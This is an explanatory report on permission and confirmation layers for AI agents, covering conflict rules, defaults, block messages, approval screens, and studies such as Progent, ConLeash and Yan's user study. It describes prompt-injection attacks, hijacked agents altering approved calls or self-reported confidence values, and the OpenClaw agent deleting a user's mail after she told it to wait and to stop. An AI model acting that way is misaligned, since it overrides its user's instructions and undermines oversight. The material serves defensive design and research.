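The rules layer must return one outcome for each call, so it needs a way to settle conflicts between rules and a default for calls that no rule covers. In the running example, a call that opens a thread labelled both Projects and Legal matches two rules that disagree, and a call that creates a mail filter matches none of the user's rules. When the layer blocks a call, it must also return a message to the agent, and the wording may affect what the agent tries next.

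### The decision as a function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, present an open-source program that runs agents on a user's own computer, and they write its decision about each tool call as a function. In the terms of the mailbox example, it is:

*D*(tool, arguments, circumstances, rules) ∈ {allow, ask, block}

Each rule has an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the circumstances. The circumstances are any information the layer has beyond the call itself, such as the time of day or the labels it has just looked up. A rule matches a call only if all three tests pass. For example, the user's rule about Legal mail has the outcome block and matches a call to any tool that reads mail, whatever the arguments, if the thread has the label Legal.

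Ordinary code computes the function, so the model's reasons for making a call don't affect the outcome. The difficult cases are calls that match several rules or none.

### Three ways to settle a conflict

The user's allow rule for Projects and her block rule for Legal both match the 12 threads that carry both labels. If she decides to trust one client, Dana, and adds a rule that allows messages to Dana's address, that rule conflicts with her rule to ask before sending anything outside the company.

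| Method | Thread labelled Projects and Legal | Message to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule wins | Block | Ask |
| The first match wins | Block if the Legal rule comes first, otherwise allow | Allow if Dana's rule comes first, otherwise ask |
| The more specific rule wins | Undecided, because neither label includes the other | Allow |

If the strictest rule wins, the user can write her rules in any order and Legal stays blocked. Anthropic uses this method in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code checks block rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broader block or ask rule. Even if the user allowed messages to Dana, she would still have to confirm each one unless she rewrote the ask rule to cover every outside address except Dana's.

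If the first matching rule wins, she can add exceptions that loosen or tighten a broader rule, but one misplaced rule can expose her Legal mail. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last match wins, according to its *Permissions* guide, so exceptions go below the broad rule. If she copied in a list from a first-match system that ended with "allow everything else", that final line would override every block above it.

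In Datasette, a program for publishing databases on the web, more specific rules take priority, so a rule about one table overrides a rule about the whole database. If two rules at the same level disagree, the block wins. That tie-break would also decide which rule applies to the thread with both labels.

People may find rules easier to work with when the more specific rule wins a conflict. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011), in *More than skin deep*, tested 54 people on six rule-writing tasks. The method for resolving conflicts made a significant difference in five of them, with accuracy differing by up to 78%. Letting the more specific rule win was more usable than Windows' method, which favours deny rules. The study covered only allow and deny, so it doesn't show how well people handle a third outcome such as ask.

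The mailbox could combine two of the methods. If a block always overrides ask and allow, and the more specific rule applies when ask and allow conflict, then Legal stays blocked and messages to Dana go out without a prompt.

Even a small difference in the order can change the outcome. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks block rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose the user allowed the sending tool in general and added an ask rule for outside addresses. Claude Code would ask her before sending a message to a client, but Docker's agent would send it without asking, because the allow rule matches first.

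A single call can also involve several objects that the rules treat differently. OpenCode blocks the call if any object triggers a block rule, and otherwise asks the user to confirm if any object triggers an ask rule. A message to both Dana and a second client would therefore need the user's confirmation, despite the exception for Dana.

### When no rule matches

If the default is allow, the user has to think of everything the assistant shouldn't do. *Policy Engine*, the documentation for the open-source library ai-tool-guard, describes this default. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a list of forbidden commands "cannot block what it does not match". When Google added tools to its Gmail server, this default would also have let the assistant use them before the user had made any decision about them.

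If the default is ask, as in OpenCode, a person sees each call that no rule covers. This works only if someone is there to answer. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, treats ask as a block when it runs without a user, according to its rules guide, *Policy engine*.

If the default is block, a case the rule writers forgot can't expose anything, but the assistant may fail at harmless work until someone adds a rule to allow it. TanStack, a publisher of open-source libraries for web developers, recommends blocking by default for untrusted agents and production software, and allowing by default only for trusted development work.

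Each tool can have its own default. The user wants the assistant to read only project mail, so the default for reading needs to be block. This also covers the many threads with neither label. For tools she has never considered, such as the one that creates filters, a default of ask would at least show her that the tool exists.

### When a lookup fails

When a lookup fails, the layer can't determine whether the rule matches, so a failed lookup differs from a rule that doesn't match. XACML, a standard language for access rules, distinguishes the two cases. *Combining algorithm*, documentation from the authorization software vendor Axiomatics, lists four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate means the software couldn't complete the evaluation.

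Suppose the assistant tries to send an update to project-team@ourcompany.example. One rule allows the message because the address is inside the company. Another requires the assistant to ask first if the list has outside members, but the company's directory is down, so that rule's result is Indeterminate. Under "permit overrides", which Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* describes, one Permit outweighs an Indeterminate result, so the message goes out. The message would also wrongly go out if a layer treated the failed lookup as "no match".

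It is safer to treat an unknown condition as true in a block or ask rule and as false in an allow rule. The layer would then ask the user about the message to the list, which is reasonable because she may know who is on it. When the layer refuses to open a thread because it couldn't get the labels, it should report to the assistant that the check failed, so the assistant can try again later instead of treating the thread as forbidden.

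Claude Code takes a similar approach to shell commands. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user, even if the command seems to only read files.

### Blocks that later rules can't override

Conflicts are harder to settle when the rules have several authors, such as a company, an application's developer and a user. Agentao goes through the rules in layers:

1. Block the call if it fails a built-in safety check.
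2. Block it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Block it if it matches a block rule set for this run.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the host, which is the application that Agentao runs inside.
5. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. Otherwise, ask if the tool's settings require confirmation, and allow the call if they don't.

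The first three steps can only block, and no later rule can undo their blocks. Among the host's rules, the first matching rule applies. If the Legal rule were in the third layer, a broad allow rule from the host couldn't restore access to those threads, but whoever starts the assistant would have to include the Legal rule in every run.

The last step is less cautious, because a tool that no rule mentions runs without a prompt unless its settings override this default. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that tool descriptions can be incomplete or manipulated by an attacker.

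One of their example rules has a related weakness, because the model writes the argument that the rule checks. The rule lets a customer-support agent send a reply if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9 and blocks the reply otherwise, so a hijacked agent could enter 0.95. The layered order is a reasonable design, but Jin and colleagues give no evidence of how well it works. They describe how Agentao would handle three workflows and report no measurements.

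Gemini CLI ranks rule authors by number instead. It divides each rule's priority, from 0 to 999, by 1,000 and adds the author's tier. Users are tier 4 and administrators are tier 5. A user's rule can reach at most 4.999, so any administrator's rule overrides it, including an allow rule. If the mailbox used this system, a company rule that allowed all mail tools would override the user's block on Legal mail. Agentao's first three layers avoid this because they contain no allow rules.

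Two sets of settings in the same product can also combine rules differently. The University of Vermont tells its staff that users can't undo an administrator's block in Claude Code's permission rules. In the separate settings for the sandbox, which restricts what shell commands can reach, permission to read overrides a ban on reading, so users can widen their access.

### Progent: rules that a solver can compare

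Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a new set of rules for each task, while ordinary software checks every call against them. Each rule has this form:

```
effect  tool  when { conditions },  fallback
```

The effect is allow or forbid. The conditions test the tool's arguments. They can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern, and they can combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback determines whether the software responds to a forbidden call by ending the run, asking the user or returning a message to the agent.

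Progent has no separate ask effect, so an ask rule is a forbid rule with a particular fallback. For a mail tool that takes a single recipient, the user's rules about sending would look roughly like this:

```
forbid send_message when { not (to match "^[^@]+@ourcompany\.example$") },
       fallback: ask the user
allow  send_message when { true }
```

Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. A message to a colleague doesn't match the forbid rule, so the allow rule lets it through. A message to a client matches the forbid rule, so the software asks the user. If two forbid rules match and only one has asking the user as its fallback, Progent applies whichever rule it reaches first, because it doesn't rank fallbacks. Conditions cover only a call's arguments, so the rule about Legal mail would need a separate lookup.

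In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email, which contains a request to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a second policy that also allows reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and the agent then posts the summary.

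Progent requires approval to add tools to a policy, because doing so can help an attacker. Restricting the recipient only removes permissions, so that change takes effect automatically. Progent distinguishes the two kinds of change with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ narrows *P* if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise it widens *P*. For each tool, the solver in effect looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Suppose the old policy lets an agent read up to 20 recent emails. Lowering the limit to 10 is a narrowing, because no number is both at most 10 and more than 20. If the new limit is 50, the change is a widening, because the agent can now read 21 emails. A change that removes a hundred permissions and adds one also counts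 as a widening.

This guarantees that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, even if a prompt injection influences the model that writes the rules. The first policy may still be wrong, and whoever approves adding more calls may still decide badly.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
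|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no later changes | 2.5% |
| Later changes, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Later changes, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every widening | 0% |

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. When other models were used as the agent on AgentDojo, task completion without attacks stayed the same or fell slightly.

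The solver contributed little to the main results. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict never stopped anything. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model writes before it sees any outside content. Rejecting every widening gave somewhat better security than approving them all.

The 0% result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness and would never approve an attacker's address. Only 6% of policy changes widened the policy, which suggests that such a reviewer would have little to do, but this percentage doesn't show how many requests a user would see in a day.

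Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all of them. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that use only the calls a task needs.

Progent can also apply fixed rules from a company or a user before the rules for the task. The task's rules can't undo a fixed forbid rule or restrict a fixed allow rule. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do, but their algorithm lets the task's rules allow any call that the fixed rules don't mention. A company that wants to set a maximum therefore has to explicitly forbid everything beyond it.

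### When to block and when to ask

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from coding agents. The practitioners were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but wanted stricter limits on destructive actions, sensitive data, privileged access and actions outside the task. Either a block or a request for confirmation could enforce those limits.

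The choice depends on whether the action has any legitimate use, whether the user could judge a request, and whether she could undo a mistake. For the mailbox, the answers might be:

| Action | Legitimate use? | Could she judge a request? | Could she undo it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a Legal thread | No, she has ruled it out | Yes | No, once the model has the text | Block |
| Send a message to a client | Often | Yes, if she sees the recipient and the text | No | Ask |
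| Remove the Legal label from a thread | Rarely, and she can do it herself | Only if the request identifies the thread | Only the label, if the assistant has already read the thread | Block |
| Create a filter that labels future mail | Sometimes | Hardly, because the mail hasn't arrived yet | Only for later mail | Block |
| Move a newsletter to the trash | Often | Yes | Yes | Allow |

The choice between asking and blocking depends on whether an action has a legitimate use, not only on whether it can be undone. A user can't recall a message to a client, but blocking such messages would stop her assistant from doing work she wants. Asking suits actions that are "usually fine but sometimes dangerous", as TanStack puts it. A block is better for an action with no legitimate use, because asking would only give a hijacked assistant a chance to get approval by mistake.

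Asking her to confirm an action she can't judge is also a poor safeguard, because her answer would be a guess. If the action is reversible and the likely harm is small, she can allow it. Otherwise, she should block it and do it herself when necessary. In some of these cases, asking would make sense if the confirmation gave her better information.

### What to tell the agent after a block

If a rule in Claude Code or Gemini CLI blocks a tool completely, the software removes it from the model's tool list, so the agent may never need to be told about the block. That doesn't work for conditional rules. For example, the assistant needs get_thread for project mail, so the tool has to stay on the list, and the assistant may still try it on a Legal thread.

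A block can also end the run. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent that does this when a user's request matches a blocking rule. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and the run ends before the request reaches the agent. Ending the run makes sense when the whole request is forbidden, but it would be excessive if the mail assistant had opened nine project threads and the tenth carried the Legal label.

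When the layer blocks a single call, it can return an error and let the agent continue. The agent can't tell from a bare "access denied" whether it used the wrong arguments, hit a temporary fault or reached a limit the user had set. It may repeat the call or look for another way to do the task, as models did with their built-in tools in Kodathala's tests.

Progent and Agentao give the agent opposite instructions after a block. Progent's default message includes a reason and the sentence "Please try other tools or arguments". Agentao instructs the model not to retry the action by other means. Progent's wording helps an agent that has made a harmless mistake, such as requesting 50 emails when the limit is 20, but it is risky if a tool the rules don't cover can produce the same forbidden result. Shi and colleagues note that when Progent runs as a proxy, it can't control an agent's built-in tools.

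A better message would rule out the result as well as the call, and tell the agent what it may still do. For the Legal thread, the layer could return something like this:

```json
{
  "status": "blocked",
  "reason": "The user allows this assistant to read only project mail.",
  "do_not": "Do not try to obtain this thread's contents another way.",
  "you_may": "Continue with other project mail, and tell the user that you could not read one thread."
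}
```

The reason states the general rule but omits the label Legal, because the label could reveal something about the thread. A detailed reason could also help a hijacked agent. If the layer explained that it checks only each recipient's domain, an attacker could look for a company mailing list with outside members. The user and the administrator can read the full explanation in the log.

Some evidence suggests that clear limits help an agent avoid irrelevant actions. Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA on 26 business tasks. Without added rules, when it had no means of answering a question, it called unrelated tools or asked for irrelevant information. After they added a rule stating what it couldn't do, it handled several of these tasks correctly in all three runs, where it had previously failed every time. But that rule applied before the agent acted, not after a block. Shi and colleagues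 didn't compare different messages after a block, and Jin and colleagues didn't measure whether their block message reduces repeated attempts.

The same problem arises when a person refuses a request. In Claude Code, a user who selects "No" can add a comment, which the software passes to the model as the reason before the work continues. If she doesn't add a comment during the main conversation, the software stops the agent's turn. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A user who declines a message to a client may want a different draft, or she may not want the assistant to contact the client at all. If the assistant doesn't know which, it might send her another draft to approve.

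The message is only advice, and a hijacked model may ignore it, so the layer should check each new attempt against the same rules. It can also stop the run and alert the user after several refusals in a row. When the assistant runs unattended, such as overnight, nobody can answer a question or correct a misunderstanding. In Jin and colleagues' design for unattended runs, the program that started the agent treats a run as failed if a block left it unfinished, so that it can alert a person or try again.

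## What must a confirmation request contain for the approval to mean something?

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research (Fortune, 2026), even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

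The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. She believes this step dropped her instruction. She sent the agent four messages from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting emails until she reached the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

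*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes from the incident that a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's sentence had the content of an ask rule, but it existed only in the text the model was working from. A rules layer stores the rule outside the conversation, so it would have paused the first deletion for her approval even if her instruction was no longer in that text. It could also have given her a stop button that refuses all further calls, whereas her messages went to the model. However, the layer would have needed to hold the Gmail token, because the agent was deleting mail through terminal commands.

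Enforcement guarantees only that the confirmation request reaches the user. The request must also give her enough information to answer it, and the enforcement layer must then do exactly what she approved.

### A poor request and a better one

Suppose the mail assistant has written to Dana, a client, about new delivery dates and attached a spreadsheet it made. The user's rule holds the message, and she sees this:

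```
Mail assistant wants to use send_message.
Reason: "Sending the update you asked for."

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

Suppose an agent asks a user to approve sending a message, but the request doesn't show the recipient or the text, and the only explanation comes from the model. If the user presses "Always allow" to save time, she may permit every later message to anyone.

Showing the call's exact arguments helps only if she can read them, so the layer has to decode the message first. A better request might look like this:

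```
Send this email to someone outside ourcompany.example?

A confirmation request must show which rule triggered it, exactly what will be sent and to whom, and what approval will do. Suppose Maria's rule is "Ask before sending to anyone outside the company", and her assistant has drafted an email to dana@client.example with a copy to ariel@ourcompany.example. The request should quote the rule, mark Dana's address as outside the company, and show the subject, "New delivery dates", and the full text: "Hi Dana, the first delivery moves to 12 November. The new schedule is attached. Maria". It should let Maria open the attachment, schedule.xlsx, and tell her that the assistant read "Delivery plan" and "Supplier prices" before making the file. It should also say that Dana and Ariel will get the text and the file, that Maria can't recall them, and that the request expires today at 17:00, with nothing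 sent if she doesn't answer.

[Send once]   [Change the draft]   [Don't write to Dana]
```

The line about the attachment is most likely to change her answer. She expected the recipient and the text, but a client shouldn't see what the company pays its suppliers, so she has a reason to open the file.

The effect line matters because the same button can have very different consequences. If the assistant asked to move a newsletter to the trash, the line could show that she can restore it, and she could reasonably answer with less care. With two ways to refuse, she can indicate whether the assistant should try another draft.

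### Who writes the request

The layer should build the confirmation request from the tool call, without asking the agent to describe it. If a prompt injection has led the agent to try to forward a contract to a stranger, the agent may describe this as a routine reply. A fluent description could make the user more likely to approve than if she had seen only the recipient's address.

Tool names and descriptions have a similar weakness, because they come from whoever wrote the tool server. Yan points out that no central authority checks that they fully describe what a tool does. The layer's developer can write the effect line for well-known tools in advance. For an unfamiliar tool, the request should show that the description comes from the server.

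The user has to see the text of the email to Dana, even though the model wrote it, because she is approving that text. The layer should display it as quoted content so that she can't mistake a sentence inside the email, such as "Recipient verified by your company", for part of the confirmation request. The agent's reason for the call can still be useful, for example when the user has forgotten what she asked for, but it should appear below the facts and be labeled as the agent's.

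### When the next step looks harmless

A request can describe a call accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send her outside auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent fill a file named report.csv with the individual invoice entries instead. Its next request is for approval to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but they don't show what the agent put in the file earlier.

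Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, then the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, a single statement connects the pending action to earlier events. In their example, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the restriction.

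The facts come from software that records the agent's calls and their effects and never relies on the agent's account of them. The software also tracks which sources went into each file. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file *z*, and the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ before writing a new file *z*′, then

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, whether or not the agent copied any particular text. This errs on the side of caution, so "Supplier prices" in the request above means that the spreadsheet might contain prices, and the user would have to look to find out.

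To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review proposed actions, half of which broke the stated restriction. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
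| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjusting for task and participant, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several steps with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain those steps.

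Even with the best confirmation screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half the requests were unsafe, so people were also expecting trouble. A user who sees one unsafe request a month may well look less closely, and Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk in that case.

The screens in the study always contained correct information. In real use, the tracking software has to find the relevant history, and a wrong summary presented as certain could mislead the user more than a request with no summary. Hossain and colleagues tested the software separately on 120 prepared violations, and it detected 89.2%. Without the links between files, its detection of violations spread over several steps fell from 86.2% to 60.0%. When it checked only for sensitive actions in general, rather than for the user's own restriction, detection of these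 violations fell to 37.5% and false alerts rose. This supports showing the user her own rule, because a generic warning doesn't identify which of her limits the action might break.

The same software can also block calls without asking for approval. In tests with two small open models as agents, blocking reduced the number of attacks that led to unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But the software needs a complete record of what the agent does. When the record was incomplete, it detected only 63.8% of the violations spread over several steps, and completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7% because it blocked whatever it couldn't assess.

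Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such unclear cases to the user instead and telling the user what evidence is missing. In the mailbox, the request might read "The assistant made this file with a program that isn't in the log, so the file's sources are unknown."

### Approving one exact call

Approval means little if the agent can change the call afterwards. Suppose the user approves the message to Dana and the layer lets the assistant proceed. A hijacked assistant could then submit a different message, and the layer would send it if it had recorded only "approved: send_message". Hossain and colleagues require the software to check the call again if the arguments change after the review.

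The layer can avoid the problem by keeping the call and running its own copy:

```
function ask(call):
    held = exact copy of the call and any attached files
    id   = fingerprint(held)
    show a request built from held, and wait for an answer

function approve(id):
    if id is expired or already used: return BLOCKED
    if any rule now blocks held: return BLOCKED
    mark id as used
    return run(held)
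```

A fingerprint is a short value computed from the whole call, so changing the call changes the fingerprint. The copy has to include attached files because a call may refer to a file only by name, and the agent could replace the contents while the user is reading. Marking the fingerprint as used prevents the agent from sending Dana the same message twice on one approval. If the agent controls the user's browser, the request should go to her phone so the agent can't approve its own call.

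The same method works for a batch. Hundreds of separate requests about old mail would be useless to someone in Yue's position, but one request could list the 300 messages the agent wants to trash, and the approval would cover those 300 identifiers. According to the screenshot she posted, the agent planned to trash everything before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Approving a description like that is riskier because the agent writes the keep list and could change it after she has agreed.

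If the user doesn't answer, the layer should let the request expire and leave the message unsent. If silence counted as approval, an agent could get a message sent by asking while she is asleep. The layer should tell the assistant that nobody answered, rather than that she refused, so that it can continue with other work and ask again when she is back. A deadline also helps keep her from approving an outdated message, since Dana may have written again by the next morning and the reply that made sense at four o'clock may no longer fit.

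### Once, for the session, or always

Many products let a user approve more than the call in front of her. How long the approval lasts and how much it covers are separate choices, although a button marked "Always allow" makes both at once. After the message to Dana, the options might be:

| The user approves | What can then run without a prompt |
|---|---|
| This message, once | Nothing further |
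| Messages to Dana, for this session | Other messages to Dana until the session ends, with text the user hasn't seen |
| Messages to Dana, always | The same, including a message that a prompt injection causes next month |
| send_message, always | Any message to anyone |

An approval that lasts for a session needs a clear end. The Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions of its own, so the layer has to define what counts as a session, for example a single task or one working day. Otherwise an assistant that runs all week could treat Monday's approval as valid on Friday.

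Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, place these choices in a wider map of the ways people take part in an agent's security. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent systems in use and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and sorted the methods into five kinds:

| Method | What the person does | Systems using it (of 21) | Papers | Burden on the person |
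|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets the folders, networks and services the agent can reach | 16 | 4 | Moderate |
| Runtime approval | Accepts or rejects individual actions | 15 | 5 | High |
| Policy specification | Writes rules | 14 | 13 | High |
| Trust and data labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 | High |
| Intent anchoring | States the task, and a model checks each action against it | 0 | 5 | None |

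Wang and colleagues say runtime approval gives a strong guarantee because every sensitive action waits for a person. They also call the approvers "OK-button machines", because one programming task can produce dozens of prompts. The guarantee therefore depends on the approvers' attention, which frequent prompting tends to exhaust. The paper's ratings of burden are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and its counts of systems rely on public documentation.

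They also point out that approvals marked "always" and approvals for a whole session can only widen what an agent may do, and that most products have no way to narrow it again. They found only two systems that can. A rules layer could give each approval an end date and show the user which ones are still in force, so she could withdraw the one for Dana when the project ends.

### ConLeash: reusing an approval within limits

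Wang, Li and Tian also worked on ConLeash, a program that offers users approvals wider than one call but narrower than a whole tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe it as software that sits between an AI application and its MCP servers and summarises each call in four parts:

- where the data comes from;
- where it goes;
- whether it is sensitive;
- what the call does, such as read, write or delete.

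Li and colleagues call this summary a boundary. A new call runs without a prompt if it fits inside a boundary that the user has already approved. If *φ* is the new call's boundary and *φ*′ the approved one, then

*φ* ⊑ *φ*′ if and only if *source* ⊑ *source*′, *destination* ⊑ *destination*′, *sensitivity* ⊑ *sensitivity*′ and *effects* ⊑ *effects*′

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". One file is no broader than its folder, and reading is no broader than reading and writing. A call that exceeds the approved boundary in even one part leads to a new prompt.

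When ConLeash asks for approval, it offers several boundaries, some broader than others. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to search for pricing data and the user allows searches anywhere in the folder /project/sales/. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of /home/ makes ConLeash ask again. For email, the options can combine a limit on attachments with a limit on recipients. The user might let the assistant send Dana files from the delivery folder, in which case a file from another folder or a different recipient would trigger a new prompt. But the boundary doesn't limit what the emails say, so the user would be approving the text of future emails without seeing it.

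The user can also state fixed limits in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. ConLeash turns these into block rules that no approval can override. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data across calls, so compressing a private file before attaching it doesn't bypass the rule.

A language model translates each call into its four parts, and ordinary software then makes the decision. This makes the decision consistent, but only as good as the translation. Li and colleagues emphasise that the decision takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the model first needs 4.69 seconds to translate each call, unless the software can prepare the model's answers in advance or reuse earlier ones.

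### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues built the ConsentBench benchmark from 984 sequences of tool calls on 13 MCP servers. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps and caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a prompt or a block. It did less well with the fixed limits, handling every step correctly in 73.9% of the multi-server sequences that broke one.

These figures mainly measure how reliably the model translates calls. A language model generated the sequences, and Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. A high score shows that the program follows its definition of a boundary, which users might not share.

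Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 calls. By the same definition, 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and "Always allow" for a whole tool detected none, as expected. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges whether each call is risky, stopped six. The researchers acknowledge that judging risk is different from checking what the user approved. For example, deleting a folder may be ordinary for a programmer but still wrong if the folder belongs to another project.

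In the user study, 16 people tried ConLeash and a conventional prompt with the choices Allow, Deny and Always Allow. One task asked the agent to email a quarterly update to people at acme.com. The agent did so, then tried to send confidential revenue figures to two outside addresses. A conventional "Always Allow" for the mail tool would let those messages go out without a prompt, whereas ConLeash would prompt the user first if the earlier approval was limited to acme.com.

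Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt. ConLeash's lasting approvals were limited, and it ran 41.9% of calls without asking because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, so a narrower version of that button may be an improvement even for people who don't read closely.

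Participants also wrote 48 fixed limits, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It could enforce limits such as "Only send emails to @acme.com addresses", but in the benchmark it couldn't apply a ban on inviting "external" people to meetings, because it has no general way to determine which addresses belong to a company. The user in the running example should therefore name her company's domain in the rule. ConLeash also can't yet express "allow for today", so she would have to remember to withdraw an approval meant for one afternoon.

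The study's main results cover which options people chose and which design they liked. When the agent in the email task moves on to the two outside addresses, a new prompt protects the revenue figures only if the user reads it and refuses.

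## Do confirmations and standing rules stop actions users did not ask for?

Unlike a block rule, an ask rule stops an unwanted call only if the user refuses it. In experiments, people have approved between 24% and 86% of the actions that researchers classed as unsafe or outside the task.

Yan's user study from August 2026 is the most direct test of standing rules. People who set their own rules in advance stopped less overreach than people who approved actions one at a time, mainly because most of their rules were ask rules.

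### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents who worked outside the software industry and analysed the results of 113 of them. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with email in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and follow-up work in the evening. The script had no attacker, and the assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

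| Condition | People | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 34 | The person allowed or denied all 18 actions |
| Model review | 44 | A language model allowed 8 actions and left the other 10 to the person |
| Own rules | 35 | The person's rules allowed, blocked or asked about each action |

People in the third group chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan assigned actions to categories in advance, so errors by the paper's separate tool classifier couldn't affect the comparison.

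The model also made the same decisions for everyone. It passed all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three necessary ones, and blocked nothing itself.

### What ran, and who approved it

| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

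After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

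Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds compared with approving everything, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Each person spent about 31 seconds setting the rules, but only once, so Yan expects the savings to grow over a longer period.

The 35 people with their own rules set 140 rules between them, and 114 of these were ask. Only 16 were never and 10 were allow. Sixteen people chose ask for all four categories. This is what happened to the group's 245 overreach actions, seven for each person:

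| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The never rules blocked every action they covered, as the software guaranteed, but they covered only an eighth of the overreach.

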